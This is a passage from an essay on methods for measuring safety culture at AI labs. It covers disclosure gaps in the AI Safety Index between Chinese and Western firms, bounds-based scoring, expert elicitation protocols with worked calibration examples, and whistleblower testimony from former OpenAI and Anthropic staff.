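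These rules mostly concern different risks from those the index emphasises. According to the institute's briefing, no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks, such as AI-assisted weapons or loss of control. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes research showing that technical standards for generative AI increasingly contain political requirements. A Chinese company that passes its security assessment may have shown mainly that its model avoids forbidden topics.

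In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies also signed a set of voluntary safety commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found very similar to international ones. DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the state-backed research institute CAICT tests models that companies register, then issues certificates and publicises results. Those results could fill some gaps in the evidence, although companies decide whether to register.

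Custom also affects who a document is for. DeepSeek has published an explanation of how its models work and how it trains them, but it addresses users and refers to their right to know. An American system card is closer to a technical report for people who study AI risks.

US law also requires some disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Researchers who discount Chinese safety work because the law requires it should discount some American disclosure for the same reason.

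### How the index allows for the difference

Each of the index's six grading sheets includes a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. The Future of Life Institute wants reviewers to judge Chinese companies in their own legal setting, but it doesn't tell them how much credit to give for following those rules. The institute says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China.

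The panel also has a member based in Beijing, Yi Zeng, who is a professor at Renmin University and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Outsiders can't tell which domains he graded or whether he read the Chinese evidence differently from his colleagues.

Chinese firms could also supply evidence through the company survey. Z.ai answered most of it, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not respond. The institute calls Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers but gave it the same D for information sharing as Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai scored lower on governance, with an F to Alibaba Cloud's D-, although Alibaba has a documented case of retaliation and Z.ai does not.

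The briefing probably helps, but its effect is unknown. To measure it, the institute could give the same evidence to two groups of reviewers and show the briefing to only one.

### The gap in each domain

If disclosure explains part of the gap between Chinese and Western companies, the gap should be smaller where grades depend less on what companies publish. The table shows the Summer 2026 letter grades converted to points and averaged for three groups. For information sharing, for example, the top three Western companies average (3.3 + 2.7 + 2.7)/3 = 2.9 and the Chinese companies average (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7)/3 = 0.9.

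| Domain | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Meta, xAI, Mistral | Top three's lead over the Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Information sharing | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Existential safety | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
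| Current harms | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Because letter grades are rounded, the true lead could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.3 points in information sharing and from 0.6 to 1.2 points in current harms, but it is larger in information sharing even at the extremes of those ranges. The lead in existential safety is small mostly because the top three also did badly.

Western labs have their smallest lead in current harms, where four of the nine indicators are benchmarks that outsiders can run on a model whatever its developer publishes. This is consistent with disclosure accounting for some of the gap in other areas. But Chinese companies could also be better at training well-behaved models than at governing themselves, in which case the larger gaps would reflect real differences in safety.

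The domain also includes safety incidents and military use. Reviewers marked xAI down over reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children, and one cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. A thin public record can help a company in this domain, because reviewers can't mark it down for failures that stay private. This may partly explain why the Chinese companies scored more than a point higher than Meta, xAI and Mistral.

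A researcher can use this domain to see how much the ranking depends on disclosure, but not as a replacement criterion for testing a culture survey, because model tests don't measure culture.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company reports to a G7 scheme and whether it has signed the European Union's code of practice. China belongs to neither group, so its companies may have less reason to take part, however careful they are.

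The comparison also depends on which Western companies we choose. Across all six domains, the Chinese companies average 0.74, while Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77. The index separates three leading labs from the other companies much more clearly than it separates China from the West.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index shows a similar pattern. DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100, one point above Meta and well above xAI's 14. Meta had prepared its own report, whereas the index's team had to gather DeepSeek's information itself, which would normally put DeepSeek at a disadvantage. Wan and colleagues found that American companies scored slightly higher on average, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. But in several pairs of Chinese and Western companies, the Chinese company scored at least as high.

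### Reporting bounds instead of zeros

A zero for missing evidence treats "we don't know" as "no". The alternative is to report the lowest and highest scores that the evidence allows. Suppose a checklist has *n* items, a company discloses its practice on *k* of them, and it meets *m* of those. Then

lowest score = m/n

highest score = (m + n − k)/n

Suppose a scorecard has ten items, and a company discloses information on four and meets three of those. Its score is 3/10 = 30% if it meets none of the six undisclosed items and 9/10 = 90% if it meets all six. The evidence is consistent with any score in that range.

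The choice of method can change a ranking, as these four invented companies show.

| Company | Items disclosed | Items met | Score with zeros for silence | Score on disclosed items only | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Hazel | 9 | 6 | 60% | 67% | 60–70% |
| Juniper | 4 | 3 | 30% | 75% | 30–90% |
| Larch | 9 | 1 | 10% | 11% | 10–20% |

If undisclosed items are scored as zero, Hazel beats Juniper by 30 points. Scoring only disclosed items puts Juniper ahead, but that method assumes Juniper's undisclosed practices are as good as the ones it chose to disclose. Within the bounds, Juniper could rank first, second or third.

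A researcher can include this uncertainty when testing a culture survey. Suppose the survey ranks four companies in the order Fir, Hazel, Juniper, Larch. Spearman's rho is 1.0 if Juniper is really third, 0.8 if it is second and 0.4 if it is first. An accurate report would give rho as between 0.4 and 1.0, whereas scoring silence as zero would have produced a perfect correlation.

In practice, bounds can be very wide. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result that matched a specific model, and nine of those results were available by launch. Companies may have tested the other models privately, so the share they tested is between 3.6% and 100%. Bounds this wide are useless for ranking, but they accurately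 reflect how little outsiders know.

New evidence narrows the ranges. If an inspector confirmed that Juniper met two of its six undisclosed items, its range would shrink to 50–90%. If the inspector found that it failed both, the range would be 30–70%. The researcher can also state the assumption needed to rank Juniper above Hazel with certainty, which is that Juniper meets at least five of its six undisclosed items.

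If an index did not penalize silence, companies could escape criticism by publishing nothing, so the penalty makes sense for an index meant to put pressure on them. But when a study uses the index's grades to test whether a survey measures safety culture, the penalty makes those grades reflect openness as well as culture. An index could serve both purposes by marking which low grades reflect known failures and which reflect missing evidence.

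### Whether silence is evidence about culture

Using bounds means treating nondisclosure as uninformative, which may be too generous. A company with impressive safety test results would usually gain from publishing them, so readers can reasonably suspect that a company that publishes nothing has poor results or none. Willingness to let outsiders find mistakes may also be part of a good safety culture.

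Some reports from China support this suspicion. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at a large AI conference in Shanghai. It reports that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority of their own, and that they are largely unconcerned about loss of control. If that is right, many of the documents are missing because the labs never did the work they would describe.

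The case against is that silence tells us little where almost everyone is silent. Suppose half of all companies have a strong safety culture. In one country, 80% of the strong companies publish their tests and 40% of the weak ones do. The chance that a silent company there is strong is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%

In another country, where companies report to a regulator instead, only 10% of strong companies and 5% of weak ones publish. The chance that a silent company is strong is now

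0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49%

If a company doesn't publish, our confidence that it is strong halves in the first country and barely changes in the second. In both countries, strong companies are twice as likely as weak ones to publish, and a company that publishes has a 67% chance of being strong. These percentages are invented, but SemiAnalysis's count suggests that China is closer to the second case.

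I would therefore give little weight to general silence from a Chinese lab, and more to silence that breaks a pattern or a promise. Examples are xAI's missing survey answers and the safety framework that Z.ai had promised but not published by June 2026. Both could have innocent explanations, but neither company can cite local custom as the reason. Even these examples are evidence about what executives will publish or promise, which may differ from how a team leader reacts when an engineer reports a problem.

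### Whether questions about speaking up travel

A staff survey can compare labs without published documents, but only if items such as "I can raise safety concerns without fear" mean the same thing to everyone.

The first difficulty is that "safety" can mean different things to Chinese and Western staff. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and ChinAI translates it as "Safety/Security" in the title of a CAICT report. Graylin and colleagues' contacts close to Chinese regulators used the term mainly for security and control of information. Two engineers might therefore strongly agree with the same survey statement about safety, while the one in Beijing is thinking of a politically sensitive chatbot reply and the one in San Francisco is thinking of a model that could help to build a weapon.

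"Raise" can also mean different things. People in some workplaces challenge a decision in a meeting, while people in others take the problem privately to a manager. A question about open disagreement would make the second kind of workplace look worse even if it fixes as many problems just as quickly. "Without fear" depends on what someone who speaks up could lose, such as a job, a visa or shares, and on whether staff believe the survey is anonymous. These differences can occur between two companies in the same city, so a researcher shouldn't assume that they follow national borders.

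Survey researchers describe the problem with a simple model:

answer = a + b × culture + error

Here *a* is the answer people tend to give at a fixed level of culture, and *b* is how strongly their answers respond to culture. Suppose two labs have the same culture, rated 3, and *b* is 0.5 in both. If *a* is 2.5 in one and 2.0 in the other, their average answers are 4.0 and 3.5. The half-point gap comes entirely from how people use the scale. Rankings within each group would still be sound, because everyone in it shares the same *a*. If *b* differs as well, the survey is more sensitive to culture in one group than in the other, and even the sizes of changes over time can't be compared between groups.

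Several steps reduce the risk. The survey can define a safety concern with examples, such as a failed test for dangerous capabilities. It can ask about events instead of feelings, for instance whether a manager replied to the last concern someone reported. Bilingual staff can answer both language versions to check the translation. Anchoring vignettes, in which everyone rates the same invented scenes, can help estimate differences in *a*.

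Researchers should also report how well the survey matches expert ratings within each country, since a match across all nine companies could come from differences in language and disclosure. But the index has only three Chinese companies, so a survey with no validity would rank them in the same order as the experts one time in six.

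## Running a structured expert elicitation on lab culture

Researchers can ask experts about a lab's culture directly instead of using a scorecard's grades. Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements so that others can examine their uncertainty and accuracy. Each expert gives a range and reasons instead of a single letter grade. The researcher also publishes how much the experts disagree, which the Future of Life Institute does not do for the AI Safety Index.

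### The steps in order

1. Write questions about things that someone could observe. "How good is this company's safety culture?" means something different to each expert. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend describing a thought experiment, meaning a measurement that is possible in principle but not in practice. For example: "If an outside body anonymously asked every engineer at this company whether anyone had told them to skip or shorten a safety test in the past six months, what percentage would say yes?"

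2. Choose and brief the experts. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Years of experience and self-rated expertise didn't predict accuracy, and the most accurate people were not among those whom peers had recommended. A researcher should therefore look for varied knowledge of the labs, not just seniority. The briefing should include practice questions, because many experts have never put numbers on their uncertainty.

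3. Collect private estimates with ranges. Hemming's team asked for a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and the expert's confidence that the range would contain the truth. They then rescaled every range to 80% confidence so that people could compare them.

4. Share the reasons without names. The aim is to find misread questions and missing evidence, not to reach consensus. One participant in the reef study had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, realised the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14.

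5. Ask for a second private estimate. Experts can leave their first answer unchanged.

6. Combine the estimates. It is tempting to average the ends of the ranges, but this can give absurd results. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues instead average the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value, which keeps both views in the result. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes the evidence on the two methods as mixed but accepts averaging the ranges as a simpler option.

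7. Publish the spread. Readers need every expert's first and second estimates, under a code name, along with the reasons.

The reef study took five weeks and needed only a conference call, emails and PDF forms.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

Three well-known methods use most of these steps but differ in how experts interact and how the researcher combines their answers.

| Method | Contact between experts | Combining the answers |
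|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous feedback over two or more rounds | Usually an average or median of the last round |
| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | One facilitated discussion between two private rounds | Usually an equally weighted average |
| Cooke's classical model | Originally separate interviews, now sometimes workshops | Weights based on test questions with known answers |

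Delphi usually outperforms simpler ways of combining judgments. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviewed experiments comparing Delphi groups with other methods. Delphi groups beat simple averages of judgments from people who had not interacted in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

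The best test of IDEA here is the reef study, because researchers later measured 13 of the 14 quantities. In the first round, the typical group's error score was about a quarter lower than the typical individual's. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. However, the study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so the discussion may not have caused the improvement.

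*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA has also helped groups predict which research findings would replicate. Rating a company from its documents is more like judging a study's credibility from a paper than like predicting starfish numbers.

Cooke's model has the most evidence behind it. Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts were so poorly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their stated probabilities. The team set performance weights using about 80% of each study's test questions, then scored the panel's combined answers on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

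That comparison used Cooke's own score, which rewards narrow ranges as well as calibration. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes earlier comparisons for scoring the method with its own formula and on the same questions used to set the weights. Holding back some questions addresses only the second objection. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted panels were slightly worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54), but scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower.

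Cooke's team also compared best estimates, which depend less on that formula. Averaging experts' medians typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting. Performance weighting therefore reduced error by 39%, which Cooke and colleagues call a 65% improvement. Pooling whole distributions with equal weights reduced error by about 32%, so most of the gain came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which doesn't require test questions.

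### Scoring an expert on ten test questions

Suppose an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% estimates for each of ten quantities. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the 5% estimate, and likewise for the other two. The three estimates divide the possible values of each quantity into four intervals. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, we should expect 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values to fall in the four intervals, from lowest to highest.

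Cooke's calibration score starts by measuring how far the observed shares *s* are from those expected shares *p*. With *M* questions,

T = 2M Σ s ln(s/p)

where the sum covers the four intervals. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The usual way to find it is from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

If the ten answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the intervals, the shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so

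T = 20 × [0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 20 × (0.139 − 0.094) ≈ 0.89

This gives a score of about 0.83. If the answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, then

T = 20 × [0.6 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.45)] = 20 × (1.075 − 0.324) ≈ 15.0

and the score is about 0.002. This expert claimed to be 90% sure of each range but missed six answers out of ten.

An expert could catch every answer by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. For each question, it compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over the whole plausible range:

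information = Σ p ln(p/r)

where *r* is the share of the plausible range that each interval covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, estimates of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while estimates of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1. The researcher averages this over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product.

The information scores below are invented.

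| Expert | Answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 63% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 37% |
| Chloe | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | Under 1% |

Chloe gives the narrowest ranges but has almost no influence. Cooke's full method also gives zero weight to anyone below a calibration cut-off, which is set to give the combined panel its best score.

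Suppose the three experts then estimate the chance that fewer than half of a lab's engineers would feel safe reporting a problem. Ana says 10%, Ben 40% and Chloe 90%. Equal weights give 47%. The performance weights, based on ten test questions about something else, are 0.63 for Ana, 0.37 for Ben and zero for Chloe. They give 0.63 × 10% + 0.37 × 40% ≈ 21%, less than half the equal-weight estimate.

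Such weights can depend on very minor details. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts with the same answer patterns as Ana and Ben. The two experts gave identical 90% ranges, and the one who scored 0.39 had four best estimates that were exactly right. Those four estimates lowered the score because the method counts a true answer that equals the 50% estimate in the interval below it.

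Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into such differences, though they treat a score far below 0.05 as a warning. They recommend at least 15 test questions for a typical one-day workshop. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. In a study of ice sheets with 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues found that seven experts' weights could vary from 0 to 1 depending on which 13 of the questions were used to set them.

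### Test questions for a subject without an answer key

Cooke's model requires test questions whose answers the researcher knows or will soon learn, but nobody can look up the true state of a lab's culture. The closest substitute is a measurement that will be published after the elicitation. Hanea and Nane think the best source of test questions is forthcoming data on the same subject, and give the example of a World Health Organization report due a month later.

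| Possible test question | Closeness to culture |
|---|---|
| What percentage of staff will agree, in the lab's next anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear? | Close |
| What percentage of last year's recommendations will the next outside audit find that the lab has completed? | Close |
| What percentage of internal safety reports will the audit find that managers answered within 30 days? | Close |
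| How many days after its next major release will the lab publish full safety test results? | Moderate |
| What percentage of the safety researchers credited on its last model will still work there in six months? | Distant |

These questions ask for percentages or days because small counts work badly. If an expert's best estimate is one resignation, their 5% estimate has to be lower. The only lower whole number is zero, which would imply a 5% chance of a negative number of resignations.

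The first three questions need a lab's cooperation. A lab or an embedded assessor could give the results to a trusted third party and release them after the experts had answered. Unpublished results from last year would also work, as long as no panel member had seen them. The researcher should write more questions than needed, since some will fail. Hemming and colleagues lost their question on stranded turtles because the agency changed how it collected the data.

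The test survey needs to be different from the culture instrument under study. Otherwise, the experts who best predicted the instrument's results would get the most weight, and the panel would agree with the instrument partly because of that weighting.

Ten questions about one lab would also be a poor test. If the lab announced layoffs just before its survey, every answer might come out lower than expected, and a good expert would fail because of one surprise. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated test questions whose answers shared a cause and found that a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts could reject up to 68%. For three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Spreading the questions over several labs and kinds of evidence would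 reduce the problem.

#### Does the skill carry over?

There is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others within a field. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if differences between experts were just luck.

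The evidence is weaker when the task changes. Hanea and Nane cite two studies that found a negative relationship between people's skill at estimating single quantities and their skill at judging how quantities depend on each other. They add that nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. Someone who follows model releases closely might predict publication dates very well but not know whether engineers are afraid of their managers.

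A researcher can partly test whether experts' skill on checkable questions carries over to judging lab culture. If experts who accurately answer questions about publication dates and resignations are also accurate about the results of staff surveys and audits, their skill extends at least that far. If they aren't, there is little reason to give their culture ratings more weight because of their accuracy on dates and resignations. Even a good result wouldn't fully show that they can judge culture, because a staff survey is only a measure of it.

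For lab culture, the main result should probably weight experts equally, with performance weights used to check how much the result changes. The test questions are still worth asking, because if the panel's 90% ranges contain only 60% of the correct answers, readers will know not to take its ranges on culture at face value.

### Why more experts add so little

Adding experts to a panel cancels out their separate mistakes but not the mistakes they share. Suppose each of *n* raters reports the truth plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of *r*. The sum of the errors contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each covariance being *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

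[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of *m* independent raters would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For seven raters and an error correlation of 0.5, this is 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 7/4 = 1.75.

| Error correlation | 7 raters | 14 raters | 100 raters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 14 | 100 | None |
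| 0.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.87 | 1.98 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5 between raters, doubling the panel from seven to 14 adds the equivalent of 0.12 of an independent rater. Keeping the panel at seven and lowering the correlation to 0.2 adds the equivalent of 1.4 independent raters. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives general limits of this kind. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes what an extra correlated expert adds as "usually very little".

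In the reef study, a panel of 58 did no better than the average group of five to nine people. Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 12 people per group, because about a quarter of their participants withdrew.

The 0.5 figure is only an illustration. Cooke and colleagues report that an analysis of older panels found very few experts with strongly correlated errors. But those experts were estimating technical quantities in their own fields. Outside raters of AI labs mostly read the same documents and news stories, so their errors could easily be more correlated. The researcher can check this by correlating the experts' errors on the test questions once the answers are known.

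Discussion between rounds can also spread errors. If one expert shares a false rumour about a lab, the others may all adjust their estimates to fit it. First-round estimates are therefore more useful for judging how independent the raters are, even if the second round is more accurate. It also makes sense to recruit people with different sources, such as auditors, employment lawyers and former staff, instead of several policy researchers who read the same newsletters.

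### Experts who use the scale differently

Differences in how strictly people rate can distort expert ratings as well as staff surveys. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has this problem on a large scale, with more than 4,200 experts rating countries on matters such as freedom from political killings, typically about five experts per country. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains that "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly.'"

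Most V-Dem experts rate only one country, so a plain average can make a country look worse just because its experts are strict. A panel that rated all nine AI companies would largely avoid this, since a strict rater would lower every score. But people with inside knowledge often know only one lab, so comparing their ratings leads to the same problem.

V-Dem's model assumes that each country has a true level *z*, which an expert perceives with some error. The expert gives a rating of 3 or more if the perceived level is above a personal threshold τ. If σ is the size of the expert's typical error and *F* is the cumulative normal distribution,

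chance of a rating of 3 or more = 1 − F((τ − z)/σ)

Suppose a lab's true level is 0.5 and two raters each have a typical error of 0.5. A lenient rater whose threshold for a 3 is 0 will give the lab at least a 3 about 84% of the time, while a strict rater whose threshold is 1 will do so about 16% of the time. The model estimates thresholds and error sizes from all the ratings together, then adjusts for strictness and gives more weight to reliable raters.

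To do that, it needs cases that several experts have rated. V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country as well as their own. It also uses anchoring vignettes, the invented cases that everyone rates. One for lab culture might read:

> Two days before a launch, an engineer finds that a safety test used an old version of the model. Her manager delays the launch by a week. An executive complains about the delay in a meeting but does not overrule it.

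Suppose two experts each rate three vignettes describing weak, middling and strong cultures. The first expert gives them 1, 2 and 3 out of 4, and the second gives them 2, 3 and 4. The first then rates Lab A 2, and the second rates Lab B 3. Lab B has the higher raw score, but each expert gave the lab the same score as the middling vignette, so these ratings are no evidence that the labs' cultures differ.

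If experts disagree about which of two vignettes describes the better culture, the wording is probably ambiguous. In 2018, V-Dem replaced its worst-performing vignettes, about 20% of the total.

The full model would be hard to fit for AI labs because there would be few ratings for each unknown. On a five-point scale, each rater has four thresholds and an error size, so seven raters scoring nine labs would produce only 63 ratings to estimate 44 unknowns. If the same raters scored six vignettes, that would add 42 ratings and only six unknowns. V-Dem assumes that thresholds differ only moderately between experts, which helps when data are thin, and a lab study would need a similar assumption.

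If none of a country's experts changes a rating for several years, V-Dem's model treats the whole period as one observation, so that repeated ratings don't count as new evidence. A researcher who surveys the same panel about AI labs every six months should treat unchanged ratings the same way. But the model can't detect a mistake that all the raters share, and their agreement will make them look reliable.

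### Elicitations on AI so far

Recent expert elicitations on AI have mostly concerned risks and timelines, not the companies building it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), the largest recent example, is a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. On average, they gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance (95% CI 16.9% to 26.4%) of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations added no new safeguards.

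That interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion, so it would shrink as more experts joined even if they all shared the same mistake. With an error correlation of just 0.1, 272 experts would provide less information than ten independent ones. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Nobody can check the five-year forecasts until 2030, so a culture panel needs some questions that resolve within months.

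*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to question the same experts repeatedly. A standing panel like this would be useful for testing claims that a lab has changed, because a difference in scores could not come from a change of raters.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) studies whether language models could replace human panellists in estimating risks. It cites earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were biased upwards. For lab culture, the models would have little evidence beyond the public record, so their errors would probably correlate strongly with one another and with those of published scorecards.

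*New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is older but came closer to the subject of lab practices. It reports answers from 51 of the 92 experts the Centre for the Governance of AI approached. The survey contained 50 statements about what leading labs should do, and on average 85% of respondents agreed with each one. Respondents weren't asked what any lab was actually like, so the results can't be used as a standard for testing a measure of lab culture.

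Its list of practices could still help with writing questions. One is that at least two people should make critical decisions about developing and releasing models. An elicitation could ask experts what percentage of a lab's releases in the past year went ahead after a safety lead objected, and an auditor with access to the release records could later supply the answer.

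## Using former employees as raters

Former employees may know things that outside experts can only guess at, such as whether a safety lead objected to a model's release, how managers reacted to bad test results, and what happened to the last person who complained. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 13 current and former lab employees pointed out that AI companies hold a lot of non-public information about their safeguards and have only weak obligations to share it (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). But each former employee saw only part of a company, and those who speak publicly are not a typical sample.

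### Testimony about OpenAI

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment and co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. On 17 May 2024, the day after he left, he posted that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time. OpenAI defended its safety practices, according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he appreciated Leike's commitment.

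Leike also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", which OpenAI's records could confirm or refute, unlike his claim that safety had "taken a backseat". Lawfare notes that OpenAI had publicly pledged the team 20% of the company's computing resources. Tech Brew describes a later New Yorker investigation that put the real share at around 1% to 2%, but that figure isn't independent confirmation if it came from Leike's own colleagues.

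The "Right to Warn" letter followed on 4 June 2024. Hilton and the other signatories asked companies to allow risk-related criticism, let people report concerns anonymously, and not punish those who go public after other routes fail. Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. The letter is therefore better evidence of how safe people felt speaking up, mostly at OpenAI, than of how the labs compare.

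OpenAI's exit agreements gave former employees a concrete reason to worry. According to The Information, the company had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, a policy that became public in May 2024 and that it has since removed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before approaching regulators. Transformer reports that OpenAI told critics it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

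Criticism continued in March 2025, when Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. In his view, a new company post leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project launched an online archive that year, The OpenAI Files, which gathers many earlier complaints about the company's leadership and culture. Counting the archive alongside the original complaints would count the same witnesses twice.

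In October 2026 David Robinson announced that he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and called its culture "broken". He says he led the writing of the safety reports for the company's major launches. He argued that a focus on rapid development makes failures more likely (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

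Days earlier, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), quotes the company's statement that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three dispute this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was accused of talking too much to outside safety groups. A researcher who classifies these departures as either "misconduct" or "retaliation" is taking a side in the dispute.

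### Testimony about Anthropic and other labs

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left on 9 February 2026. He warned in his letter that "the world is in peril", but he meant a series of interconnected crises as well as AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. A warning that broad is weak evidence about Anthropic's culture in particular. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at around the same time, for various reasons.

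Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 was more useful for comparing labs because he had spent three years researching pretraining (the first stage of building a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, which reported the resignation in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026).

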